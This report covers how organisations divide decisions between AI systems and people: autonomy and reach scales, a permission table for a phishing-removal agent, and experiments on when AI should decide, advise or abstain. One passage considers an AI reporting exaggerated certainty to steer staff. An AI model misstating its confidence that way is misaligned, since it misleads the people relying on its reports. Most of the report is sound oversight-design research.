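A level of autonomy does not measure how much damage an AI could do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) therefore adds a second scale to Feng and colleagues' five roles, for agency, meaning what the system can perceive and affect. At the first level, the AI works only on material that someone gives it. At the second, it has local tools but no outside access, and at the third, it can read outside sources. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft, and at the fifth, changes that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

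Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, determined by what the tool does and how hard its effects are to undo in practice. It does not depend on whether a person has to approve the action. A manager's signature on a payment to the wrong account does not make the money any easier to recover. Approval can make a mistake less likely if the approver is paying attention, but it does not reduce the harm when a mistake happens.

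An organisation can set the two scales separately but has to consider them together. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the system's reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably. Software that scans new legislation and posts summaries on an internal page can run unattended, because it can't alter any official record. Letting software file contracts in an official register unattended is the hardest to justify. Safin and Balta draw this trade-off as a set of curves, which they describe as a sketch that assumes no formal relationship.

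Two of their design tactics reduce the AI's reach while leaving it useful. In "tool fencing", the tool itself rejects requests outside set limits, so the restriction holds even if the AI tries to break it. In "write staging", the AI writes to a draft or holding area, and the change becomes final only after a separate step. Until that step, even an action that would normally be hard to undo is easy to undo.

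One of Safin and Balta's examples shows an autonomy level changing during a project. A public-sector organisation used AI to sort incoming documents, summarise them and email each one to the right department. At first, an expert had to confirm each item before it went out. As the sorting became more accurate, the organisation dropped this check but kept a rule that sent low-confidence items to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates before or after the change, so the example illustrates the method but doesn't show that the change was safe.

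They also rated these emails as easy to undo, because a colleague who receives the wrong document can correct the mistake. That is reasonable inside one organisation, but if the same tool sent a customer somebody else's medical details, nobody could undo it. The rating therefore has to account for who receives the result as well as the kind of tool.

### Rating ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from MIT CISR, a business research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a matrix for choosing an action's autonomy level based on its ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is high when the data doesn't clearly determine the answer. Risk is how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. The paper's examples come from One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than 50 AI agents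 in early 2026.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns. An agent selects groups of customers for marketing campaigns. | Consequential: automate within strict limits, with people handling exceptions. Agents upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets. |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let people and AI experiment. Agents draft campaign ideas, and marketing staff choose among them. | Strategic: people lead and AI supports them. An agent recommends how to manage power use across the network. |

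The top right-hand cell goes against the common rule that a person should make every high-risk decision. When the data determines the answer, a firm limit on the AI may protect customers better than a tired employee. One New Zealand decided that it must never quote a customer a wrong price, and used that constraint to work out which requests its AI agents could handle and which needed a person. Its leaders judged that sending every question to a person would slow the service without necessarily improving the outcome.

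Decisions also move between cells. The company's marketing agents began by drafting content, which is low risk because staff can fix a poor draft before anyone else sees it. The marketing teams are now building agents that run whole campaigns and adapt them to customers' behaviour, which MIT CISR places in the strategic cell. Drafting an advertisement is much the same task in both cases, but in the second no employee checks the draft before customers see it. MIT CISR describes the network agents' power decisions as human-led, but the company has gradually added automation that adjusts the network without waiting for a person.

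The matrix has two gaps. First, it combines the size of a mistake with the difficulty of reversing it. A large mistake can be easy to reverse, such as hiding 5,000 genuine emails for an hour, and a mistake that affects only one message can be permanent, such as destroying a signed contract. Second, it rates the consequences of a wrong decision but has no separate rating for those of a late one, even though delay causes most of the harm in some workflows.

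The evidence behind these frameworks is thin. MIT CISR drew on about 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, and One New Zealand approved some of the material about itself. ExxonMobil's own staff wrote its framework and reported on two of the company's systems. Safin and Balta offer two worked examples. All three describe what careful organisations do, but none compares organisations that use such a method with those that don't. The frameworks are best used as checklists that make people state their reasons, and the levels themselves should remain open to testing.

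### A worked example: removing phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into giving away a password or paying a criminal. Suppose a company has an AI agent that handles phishing emails that the spam filter misses. When an employee reports a suspicious message, the agent examines it, finds copies in other mailboxes and removes them. The company can set the agent's authority in five steps.

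The security team first splits the workflow into actions, because a permission such as "remove phishing emails" covers several. The agent has to read the reported message, search other mailboxes, take the copies away and warn the people who received them. It might also block the sender's whole domain, which is every address ending in the same company name. The team then divides "take the copies away" into two actions. The agent first moves the copies to quarantine, a holding area from which staff can restore them, and permanent deletion comes later. This division is called write staging, and it simplifies filling in the rest of the table more than any other choice does.

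**The team should rate each action for consequence, reversibility and ambiguity.** The consequence rating should cover both acting wrongly and acting late. Suppose a typical phishing email reaches 300 people, 1% of them would enter their password within an hour, and an analyst takes an hour to respond. Three accounts are then compromised each time the agent waits for her. Suppose also that of every 20 messages the agent flags, 19 are attacks and one is genuine. Waiting for the analyst on all 20 would lead to 57 compromised accounts, whereas letting the agent quarantine them at once would mean that 300 people receive one genuine message late.

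The balance is different for permanent deletion. Once the copies are in quarantine, nobody can click on them, so waiting a day for an analyst does almost no harm. But if the agent deleted the one genuine message, it would destroy all 300 copies. Therefore, even with the same error rate, it makes sense to let the agent quarantine messages on its own but require a person to approve each deletion.

Some actions also involve more ambiguity than others. An email that links to a known fake login page is clearly phishing. An email from a real supplier announcing new bank details might be fraudulent or legitimate, and deciding whether to block that supplier's domain requires knowledge of the business that the agent probably lacks.

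The team sets a level for each action, starting with any legal limits, including the rules on reading employees' mail. It can then ask whether the action is easy to undo, or whether staging could make it so. If so, and if delay would do harm, the agent may act alone within limits. If the action is permanent and can wait, a person approves it first. If it is also highly ambiguous, the agent only recommends. The team should raise these starting levels only on evidence from tests.

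**A named person should answer for the result.** The telecom company One New Zealand deploys no agent without a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned the agent that reconciled its accounts, and a finance manager in the AI team looked after it day to day. The owner should have the power to change the agent's autonomy level, and not simply be whoever clicks "approve". Otherwise the blame for a badly chosen level falls on the analyst who had to work with it, the pattern Green found in government policies on human oversight.

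**The record can include when the permission expires.** Feng and colleagues suggest certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate and that lapse when its tools or surroundings change. An internal record can work the same way. The company might reopen the decision when it changes the model, gives the agent a new tool or finds a serious mistake, and in any case on a fixed date.

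The finished table uses Feng and colleagues' role names as Safin and Balta present them, with an observer who can intervene as well as watch.

| Action | If the agent is wrong | Can staff undo it? | Ambiguity | Autonomy level and limits | Accountable person | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reported message | Little harm, though the agent sees private content | Nothing changes, but a leak would be permanent | Low | Observer. The agent has read-only access. | Security operations manager | 30 September 2027 |
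| Search other mailboxes for copies | A broad search exposes many people's mail | As above | Low | Observer. The agent may search only for the reported sender, subject and links. | Security operations manager | 30 September 2027 |
| Move copies to quarantine | Genuine messages arrive late | Yes, for 30 days | Medium | Observer for up to 500 mailboxes per message. An analyst approves anything larger. | Security operations manager | 31 March 2027 |
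| Warn the recipients | A false alarm wastes time | No, but staff can send a correction | Low | Observer. The agent uses fixed wording and writes only to employees. | Security operations manager | 31 March 2027 |
| Delete quarantined copies permanently | The company loses a contract or evidence of an attack | No | Medium | Approver. An analyst approves each batch. | Security operations manager | 31 March 2027 |
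| Block a sender's domain | A supplier or customer can't reach the company | Partly. Staff can lift the block, but rejected messages may never arrive. | High | Operator. The agent recommends and an analyst applies the block. | Head of IT | 31 March 2027 |

The company's own record would put a name beside each job title. The quarantine row has an earlier date than the reading and searching rows because quarantining gives the agent the most power to disrupt other people's work without asking first.

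Other organisations could reasonably fill in the table differently. A law firm that receives court deadlines by email might find even an hour in quarantine too long, and require an analyst's approval before the agent quarantines a message from a court. A small charity with no analyst on duty at weekends might let the agent block domains, then review the blocks on Monday. With the ratings in the table, a colleague can see which judgement she disagrees with.

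The limits in the table don't restrict the agent until someone builds them into the software. Outlook, for example, separates permission to read and change mail from permission to send it, so the company can withhold permission to send until it has fixed the wording of the warnings. The quarantine tool should enforce the 500-mailbox limit by refusing any larger request, regardless of the agent's instructions. The software should also enforce the expiry dates. If nobody renews the quarantine permission by 31 March, the agent should lose the ability to move messages and go back to recommending, and an analyst should move them until the manager signs again.

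## Dividing cases between the AI and the person

An autonomy level applies to a kind of action, but the cases within it can differ. The phishing agent may be almost certain about one reported email and undecided about the next. The company could use selective automation, letting the agent settle the cases where it is confident and sending the rest to an analyst. The company then has to decide how confident the agent must be. The right threshold depends on how well people handle the same cases, so a round figure such as 90% may not be suitable. Agarwal and colleagues derived a rule for finding this threshold and tested the rule's predictions in an experiment with 3,501 people.

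### Comparing the AI with a person who sees its advice

Suppose the task is to judge whether a statement is true. The AI gives each statement a calibrated probability *x* of being true, so if it decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If a person decides after seeing *x*, she is right with probability *V*(*x*). An organisation can estimate *V*(*x*) by showing people the AI's probabilities for statements already known to be true or false, then counting how often people judge correctly at each value of *x*.

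The best accuracy the organisation can get on a case is then

*W*(*x*) = the largest of *V*(*x*), *x* and 1 − *x*.

If *V*(*x*) is the largest, the person should decide. Otherwise the AI should. The table applies this to four values from the experiment.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person who sees *x* decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
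| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | The AI, answering "false" |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | The person |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | The person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | The AI, answering "true" |

The two accuracies are equal at about 0.33 and 0.69, so people should decide the statements between those values and the AI should decide the rest. A 90% threshold would therefore be far too high for this task. The AI should decide alone even when it is right only seven times in ten, because people who see its advice do no better.

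This rule would never assign a perfectly rational person's cases to the AI. After seeing *x*, she could always copy the AI's answer, so she would be at least as accurate as the AI, and her own knowledge could make her more accurate. Automation improves accuracy only because real people depart from good advice too often. At 0.81, a participant who knew nothing about the subject and simply agreed with the AI would have beaten the average participant by two percentage points.

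The rule assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she sees. Her accuracy should be the same whether a stated 0.7 is the AI's exact assessment or the average of a group of statements, half at 0.5 and half at 0.9. If the assumption holds, one measured curve is enough to predict the accuracy of any division of cases and any form of advice, including untested ones. Otherwise, an organisation would have to test each arrangement separately.

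### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues measured the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 people from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants. They chose the sample to resemble US adults in age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant judged 30 statements, about 65% of them true, that annotators had written from Wikipedia articles. Participants saw each statement with the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, entered their own probability with a slider, and then learned the correct answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20.

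The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and used the probabilities it assigned to the two words as a raw score. They calibrated the scores by replacing each one with the share of statements with similar scores that were true.

Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, and would have judged 73.3% correctly by copying the AI every time. The totals are almost the same because participants did much better than the AI on statements where it was uncertain and much worse on those where it was confident.

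The main reason they did worse was overconfidence in what they knew or had looked up. When participants reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that accuracy would rise by 1.7 points if participants gave their own information its proper weight, but by only 0.1 points if they did the same for the AI's assessment. This suggests that an organisation with similar staff would gain more from showing them how often their own judgements are wrong than from urging them to trust the AI.

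The second stage, in September 2024, tested whether the curve could predict how well different policies would work. 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies in random order. Four of the policies combined the two settings.

| | AI's probability shown to the person | AI's probability withheld |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides confident cases | Predicted 75.1%, observed 74.9% | Predicted 74.8%, observed 74.7% |
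| A person decides every case | Predicted 73.5%, observed 72.3% | Predicted 67.3%, observed 68.9% |

Accuracy in the top row covers all the statements, including those the AI decided. The 73.5% is only loosely a prediction, because it was the actual result in the first stage, which had already used that policy. The other three figures come from applying the curve to policies that no participant had yet experienced. In the right-hand column, people still knew what share of their statements was true, which was 65% when they decided everything and 57% when they received only the uncertain cases.

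Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about raised accuracy by 2.6 points when people saw its advice. This arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI, so the people's decisions improved accuracy too.

The predictions were furthest off for people who had neither advice nor automation, who did 1.6 points better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be somewhat easier for people too. If so, the rule's assumption is slightly wrong, since accuracy depends on the kind of statement as well as the probability on the screen. The error was too small to change the order of the four policies.

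### Why advice matters less after automation

When people decided every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others added 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Advice helps most when it is confident. Someone who learns that a statement has a 95% chance of being true can usually get it right from that alone, but if the chance is 50%, she has to rely almost entirely on her own research. Selective automation removes the confident cases, which are the ones where advice would have helped people most. When the AI's estimate is between 0.33 and 0.69, people who see it are right roughly 62% to 69% of the time, and telling them whether it is 0.45 or 0.55 hardly affects their accuracy.

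The two settings are therefore partial substitutes. The quality of the AI's advice matters a great deal if the law requires a person to decide every case. But if the organisation is allowed to automate the cases where the AI is confident, it can withhold the AI's recommendations on the rest with almost no loss of accuracy. That could suit a company worried about automation bias, because an analyst who sees no recommendation cannot follow one without checking it.

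Withholding the AI's probability from the person also changes which cases the AI should decide. It should then take those with a probability of at most 0.39 or at least 0.68. At 0.35, for example, the AI is right 65% of the time. A person who sees the probability does at least as well, but one who knows only that 57% of the statements she judges are true is right about 64% of the time, so the AI should take the case.

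Automation also saved people a lot of time. Participants who decided every statement with the AI's advice spent about 45 seconds on each. When the AI decided some of the statements, the average human time across all statements fell to 20 seconds with advice and 16 seconds without it. Automation without advice took the least human time of the four versions, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the best.

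A more elaborate system might ask the person for her own probability and combine it with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best statistical combination would be 75.3% accurate. They observed 74.9% accuracy when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest with its advice, so this simpler division captured nearly all of the available gain.

### Three signals instead of a probability

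The fifth policy, "stoplight", left every decision to a person but made the advice coarser. It sorted the AI's probabilities into three groups: below 0.40, from 0.40 to 0.68, and above 0.68. Participants saw only the group's average, which was 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81. The name comes from the red, yellow and green labels that a real system might use, though the experiment used numbers so that the wording would not affect the results.

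Participants were right 72.5% of the time under this policy, compared with 72.3% when they saw the exact probability. The predicted accuracy was 73.2%. So they did as well with three signals as with a full scale, and put in about the same effort.

Little was lost because three straight lines fit the measured curve well. Averaging does no harm where *V*(*x*) is straight, only where it bends. For example, if people are right 70% of the time at one probability and 80% of the time at another, showing them the midpoint in both cases gives 75%, which is also the average of the two. The measured curve is also convex, with high accuracy at both ends and a sag in the middle, so coarser advice may come close to exact advice but cannot beat it.

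That result depends on the task and the people. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which the AI had all the information that people had, and a signal with only two values beat full disclosure.

The AI could also exaggerate to make up for people giving its advice too little weight, for example by reporting certainty whenever its true probability was 0.75 or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated, but did not test on participants, that this would bring accuracy to 74.7% if people believed the exaggerated figures. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% for honest advice, because the exaggeration would have hidden useful differences between cases. An organisation that tried this would therefore be relying on its staff never noticing the exaggeration.

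### The argument that authority keeps people working

One objection to automation is that people who lose the right to decide may stop trying. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this argument mathematically in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate by replacing the boss's own research with an AI.

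The AI identifies the organisation's best option with probability *E*. The employee learns the options' values with probability *e*, and a higher *e* takes more effort. Her best option is worth *b* to her and α*B* to the organisation. The organisation's best option is worth *B* to the organisation and β*b* to her. Both α and β are at most 1, and higher values mean that the two sides' interests are more closely aligned.

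If the AI has authority, the employee's research makes a difference only when the AI has found nothing. The expected benefit to her of finding the answer is

(1 − *E*)*b*.

If she has authority, her research also makes a difference when the AI has found something, because she can choose her own favourite over the AI's. That is worth an extra *b* − β*b* to her, and the expected benefit becomes

(1 − *E*)*b* + *E*(*b* − β*b*) = (1 − *E*β)*b*.

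This is larger whenever β is below 1, so she works harder when she has authority. The organisation's expected return is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if the AI decides and *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if she decides.

Suppose the home insurer is choosing a builder for each damaged house, and its AI identifies the best builder half the time. The handler's favourite builder is worth 90% as much to the insurer as the best one, and the best one is worth half as much to her as her favourite. With the simple cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use as an illustration, she finds the answer 50% of the time if the AI has authority and 75% of the time if she does. If *B* is the best builder's value to the insurer, the insurer gets an average of 0.725*B* when the AI has authority and 0.8*B* when she does. The insurer therefore does better by giving her authority, even though she will sometimes pass over the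 best builder for her own favourite.

In the same example, without any AI, the handler would research every case and the insurer would get 0.9*B*, more than in either arrangement with the AI. To match that, the AI would have to identify the best builder about 89% of the time if it had authority, or 90% if the handler did. A moderately good AI makes the insurer worse off, because the handler relies on it and does less research. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes want an AI that is less reliable than it could be. It may even want an "antagonistic" AI, one biased towards options that staff dislike, so that they work harder to avoid its choices.

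The model contains no data, and these results depend on people responding strongly to the AI. In the example, a handler without an AI always finds the right answer, but unaided participants in the fact-checking experiment were right only 69% of the time. Athey and colleagues prove that a more reliable AI is always better if effort does not respond too much to it. The argument for giving the employee authority also depends on a conflict of interest. If she wants exactly what the organisation wants, β is 1, the two expressions for her benefit are identical, and authority has no effect on her effort.

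### The recruiters and the weaker AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a better AI makes people work less. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to review 44 job applications and choose whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which choices were correct. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

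He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or almost always. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. Before the 32 applications that counted, they reviewed four without it and eight with it, learning the correct answer each time. The figures below combine the averages for recruiters without AI and his estimates of each AI's effect.

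| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs "fell asleep at the wheel" and made worse decisions, but the evidence for worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The gap was larger on a ten-point score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but it was still only borderline statistically significant.

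The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 38% less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, which suggests that the weaker AI made people work harder than usual, while the stronger one left their pace much the same. His other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the two AI groups.

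Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, makes a more basic objection. Deciding alone, the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, about ten percentage points better than the recruiters managed with either imperfect AI. The recruiters who had it overrode it often enough to lose most of its advantage, and would have done better if they had been less attentive. The same pattern appears in the wider research on combining people with AI.

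Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the two AIs with different wording as well as different percentages. They said one had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had been performing "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell whether the recruiters responded to the wording or the percentages. If it was the wording, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

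The recruiters' results therefore support the same approach as Agarwal and colleagues' rule when an organisation is free to automate. If a person must make every decision, a weaker AI might keep her more alert, but this experiment does not show that she would make better decisions.

### How much the loss of effort cost

Showing fact-checkers the AI's probability that a statement was true also made them put in less effort. Agarwal and colleagues recorded how long participants took, whether they clicked the search link, and whether they reported using outside sources, and all three fell by roughly a tenth. The reduction was concentrated on statements where the AI was confident. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance.

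This had little effect on what they knew. The researchers estimated how often each participant would have been right using only her own information. Showing the AI's probability lowered that figure by 0.1 points overall, which is too small to distinguish from zero. It fell by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false, but there were few of those.

Reduced effort would change the best policy only if people slackened so much that confident advice left them less accurate than vague advice. The curve would then bend downwards towards its ends, and hiding the AI's confidence could help, but the measured curve did not bend this way. The best policy also takes the confident cases away from people, so their loss of effort on those cases does no harm.

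The result is less reassuring for a permanent job. The typical participant in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, was paid for every correct answer and learned immediately whether she was right. A claims handler may work with the same AI for years without being paid per correct answer or getting immediate feedback, and the experiment did not measure how much effort people make after that long. The insurer could measure *V*(*x*) again after several months and adjust the thresholds if *V*(*x*) has changed.

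### Algorithms that learn when to defer

Computer scientists have their own version of the rule, called learning to defer. The algorithm uses past cases to estimate which new cases a person is likely to decide better than the AI, then sends those to the person and leaves the rest to the AI. It assigns each case before anyone starts on it, unlike systems in which the person or the AI can hand a case over partway through.

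Agarwal and colleagues, who call these methods "algorithmic triage", criticise them for assuming that a person's accuracy on a case stays the same whatever happens to the other cases. This ignores what a person can infer from how the cases are divided. Suppose an AI may answer "true" by itself but never "false", as the insurer's AI may pay small claims but not refuse them. If people can't see the AI's probabilities, the best policy is for the AI to handle every statement to which it gives a probability above 0.58 of being true. The remaining statements are much less likely to be true, and a person who realises this will be more willing to answer "false".

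The fixed-accuracy method predicts that people will judge those remaining statements correctly 61.2% of the time, based on how they judged them when they were mixed in with all the others. The curve, which accounts for what people know about the mix, predicts 65.3%. No participant worked under this policy, so both figures are untested predictions. But an insurer that used the lower figure could underrate its claims handlers and let the AI settle claims that they would judge better.

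The same applies to how the insurer briefs its staff. Handlers who don't know that the AI has already paid the simple claims may treat the rest as an ordinary sample and approve too many of them. The insurer can easily tell them what proportion of these remaining claims usually turns out to be valid, without revealing the AI's view of any single claim.

### What changes with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by 2026, so Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier OpenAI model from mid-2026. They obtained the newer model's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and combined them with the curve from 2024, without recruiting new participants.

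| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything with its advice | Best division | Share of cases that go to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, as in the experiment | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without internet access | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from those above because they cover only the 5,000 statements.

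With the newer model and internet access, people would still check 139 of every 1,000 statements, but this would add only three or four correct answers. Most of those 139 lie close to the thresholds, where the person and the AI are almost equally accurate. An organisation might reasonably decide that the gain is not worth the salaries, or have people check only the small group of statements near 0.5.

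The middle column matters most to organisations that are legally required to have a person decide. With GPT-4o, that requirement lowered accuracy by 1.6 points compared with the best division, and people with advice were still slightly more accurate than the AI alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol and internet access, it lowers accuracy by 3.7 points, and people with advice are less accurate than the AI alone. If people kept discounting advice as they did in 2024, the loss would grow as the AI improved. Accuracy on this kind of task would then not be a reason for the requirement, though there may still be other good ones, such as giving the customer somebody to argue with.

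These estimates assume that people would respond to a probability of 0.95 from the new model exactly as they did to one from the old, but they might not. If the new model had a better reputation, people might follow it more often, which would raise their accuracy, or they might stop checking altogether. The newer model's score is also uncertain. The researchers checked 20 of the statements it had supposedly misjudged and found that the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. On the other hand, a model with internet access might have found the database itself, although its many errors suggest that it did not do so routinely.

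### Using the rule in other work

The thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69 come from one group of people doing one task, so an organisation shouldn't copy them. The participants were members of the public with no training in fact-checking. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found the opposite bias in professional radiologists, who gave the AI's findings too little weight but were not overconfident in their own. An insurer would need to measure the curve with its own handlers. It probably needn't set separate thresholds for each handler, because tailoring the policy to groups of fact-checkers divided by skill, effort or confidence raised predicted accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

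Measuring the curve also requires cases with known answers. A researcher can look up whether a town has 4,000 inhabitants, and the statements in the experiment were politically neutral. But whether a policy covers damage from a slow leak may depend on how a court would read one clause. The insurer could use claims that an ombudsman or a panel of senior handlers has settled, but the curve would then show how often handlers agree with those decisions, and the AI's calibration would also be measured against them.

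The experiment counted every mistake equally, which few businesses would do. Agarwal and colleagues note that *V*(*x*) can measure something other than accuracy, so the insurer could compare expected costs. Suppose wrongly refusing a small claim costs £400 in complaints and lost customers, while wrongly paying one costs £100. If a claim has a 30% chance of being valid, refusing it is more likely to be correct, but the expected cost is 0.3 × £400, or £120. The expected cost of paying it is 0.7 × £100, or £70.

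Now suppose handlers who see such claims wrongly refuse 10% of them and wrongly pay 20%. Their mistakes cost an average of £60 a claim, which is £10 less than having the AI pay every such claim. If a handler's time costs more than £10 a claim, the AI should pay, even though it rates the claim as probably invalid.

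## Limiting what the AI may advise

If the law or the organisation reserves a decision for a person, the organisation can still choose what AI advice she sees. Limiting that advice leaves all her options open but always discards some information, so there would be no reason to limit it if she weighed advice perfectly. In practice, people copy advice without checking it, give it too little weight or get tired of reading it, so showing them less can lead to better decisions.

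The table shows how the home insurer might use each of the common limits.

| Limit | At the insurer | Problem it addresses | Information it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred subject or conclusion | The AI never recommends refusal. | Some advice is unlawful, or does too much harm when it is wrong. | The AI's view of the cases where it would have given that advice |
| Abstention | The AI makes no recommendation when the chance of cover is close to 50%. | Weak advice can mislead, and checking it takes effort. | Which way the AI leaned |
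| Coarse signal | The handler sees "probably covered" or "probably not covered". | People misjudge exact probabilities. | Differences between cases with the same label |
| Several options | The handler sees three amounts, with a reason for each. | People accept a single answer too readily. | How strongly the AI favoured one of them |
| Analysis only | The handler sees the relevant clauses and any inconsistencies in the file. | People stop forming their own conclusions. | The AI's conclusion |

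### What a blank comes to mean

An organisation may bar the AI from giving certain advice because the law forbids it, as Illinois law forbids therapeutic recommendations that no professional has approved. It may also bar advice because it decides that a wrong recommendation would do more harm than a missing one, as the insurer does with refusals.

Suppose the AI assesses 1,000 claims. Without the limit, it would recommend paying 800, recommend refusing 150, and make no recommendation on 50. With the limit, the handler sees "pay" on 800 claims and a blank on 200. Three quarters of those blanks are claims the AI would have recommended refusing. If the AI is usually right, most of the blank claims she reads will turn out to be weak, and she will start to treat a blank as a recommendation to refuse, even if nobody tells her to.

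This defeats the purpose of the limit and also hides which claims the AI was unsure about. If the AI could recommend refusal, the handler would know which 150 claims it judged invalid and which 50 it was unsure about. Instead, all 200 are left blank, and if she refuses blank claims out of habit, she will refuse 50 that the AI never judged invalid.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes the decision a person makes with no AI from the one she makes when a working AI gives no recommendation. The two can differ because how she interprets a recommendation, or its absence, depends on how the system makes recommendations overall. The insurer therefore can't predict what handlers will do with claims that get no recommendation from how they worked before they had the AI.

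The insurer can reduce the leak by also withholding some "pay" recommendations at random.

| Share of "pay" recommendations withheld | "Pay" recommendations shown | Blank claims | Share of blanks the AI would have recommended refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 75% |
| 12.5% | 700 | 300 | 50% |
| 25% | 600 | 400 | 37.5% |
| 50% | 400 | 600 | 25% |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 15% |

The AI would recommend refusing 15% of all claims, so the leak disappears only when it recommends nothing. Each further reduction also requires withholding more recommendations. Withholding the first 100 lowers the last column by 25 percentage points, but going from 25% to 50% withholds another 200 and lowers it by only 12.5. If a claim takes a handler four minutes with a "pay" recommendation and ten without, withholding a quarter of those recommendations adds 20 hours of work per 1,000 claims. Handlers also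 lose advice that was usually correct.

The software has to make the random choice once for each claim and keep it. If it chose again whenever a handler opened the file, she could reopen the claim until "pay" appeared, and a claim that stayed blank after several attempts would almost certainly be one the AI would not recommend paying. The software must also apply the random choice to every kind of claim. If it withheld "pay" only on small claims, a blank on a large one would still show that the AI did not recommend paying it.

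Barring the AI from advising on a subject reveals less about what it would have advised than barring it from a particular conclusion. If the AI makes no recommendation on any subsidence claim, its silence gives the handler no new information, because she already knows the claim is about subsidence. However, the insurer loses the AI's help with valid subsidence claims, and the AI can still recommend refusing other kinds of claim.

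### How people react when the AI abstains

Abstention is meant to remove the advice that is most likely to be wrong. It can also change how people treat the advice they still receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed checks on attention and understanding.

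Participants made eight decisions each. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice, but they never learned whether they were right. Every scenario had two good options, and the AI recommended only those. It advised 213 participants on all eight decisions. For the other 242, it displayed "No advice available" on two randomly selected decisions between the third and the sixth. Those participants had read that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial.

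The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 with the highest self-rated financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention affected the two groups differently, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall among less confident participants could be due to chance. The two effects nearly cancel out across the whole sample, so a company that looked only at the average would have concluded that abstention made no difference.

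Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in confident participants' use of advice. When their first answer was wrong, 61% of those in the abstention group took the AI's advice before the first abstention and 67% did afterwards. In the group that always received advice, the figure fell from 57% to 41%. An exploratory analysis also suggested that abstention made confident participants' final answers more accurate, compared with its effect on everyone else.

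Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly reconciling the AI's advice with one's own judgement. Confident participants reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But they rated the burden only after finishing the tasks, and the researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance.

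Another possible explanation is that some confident participants may have stopped listening because the AI had told them to switch for no benefit. On two decisions, the AI recommended the alternative good option to the group that always received advice, even if they had already chosen a good one. The researchers found no sign that people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but with only 115 confident participants across both groups, that check can't rule out this explanation.

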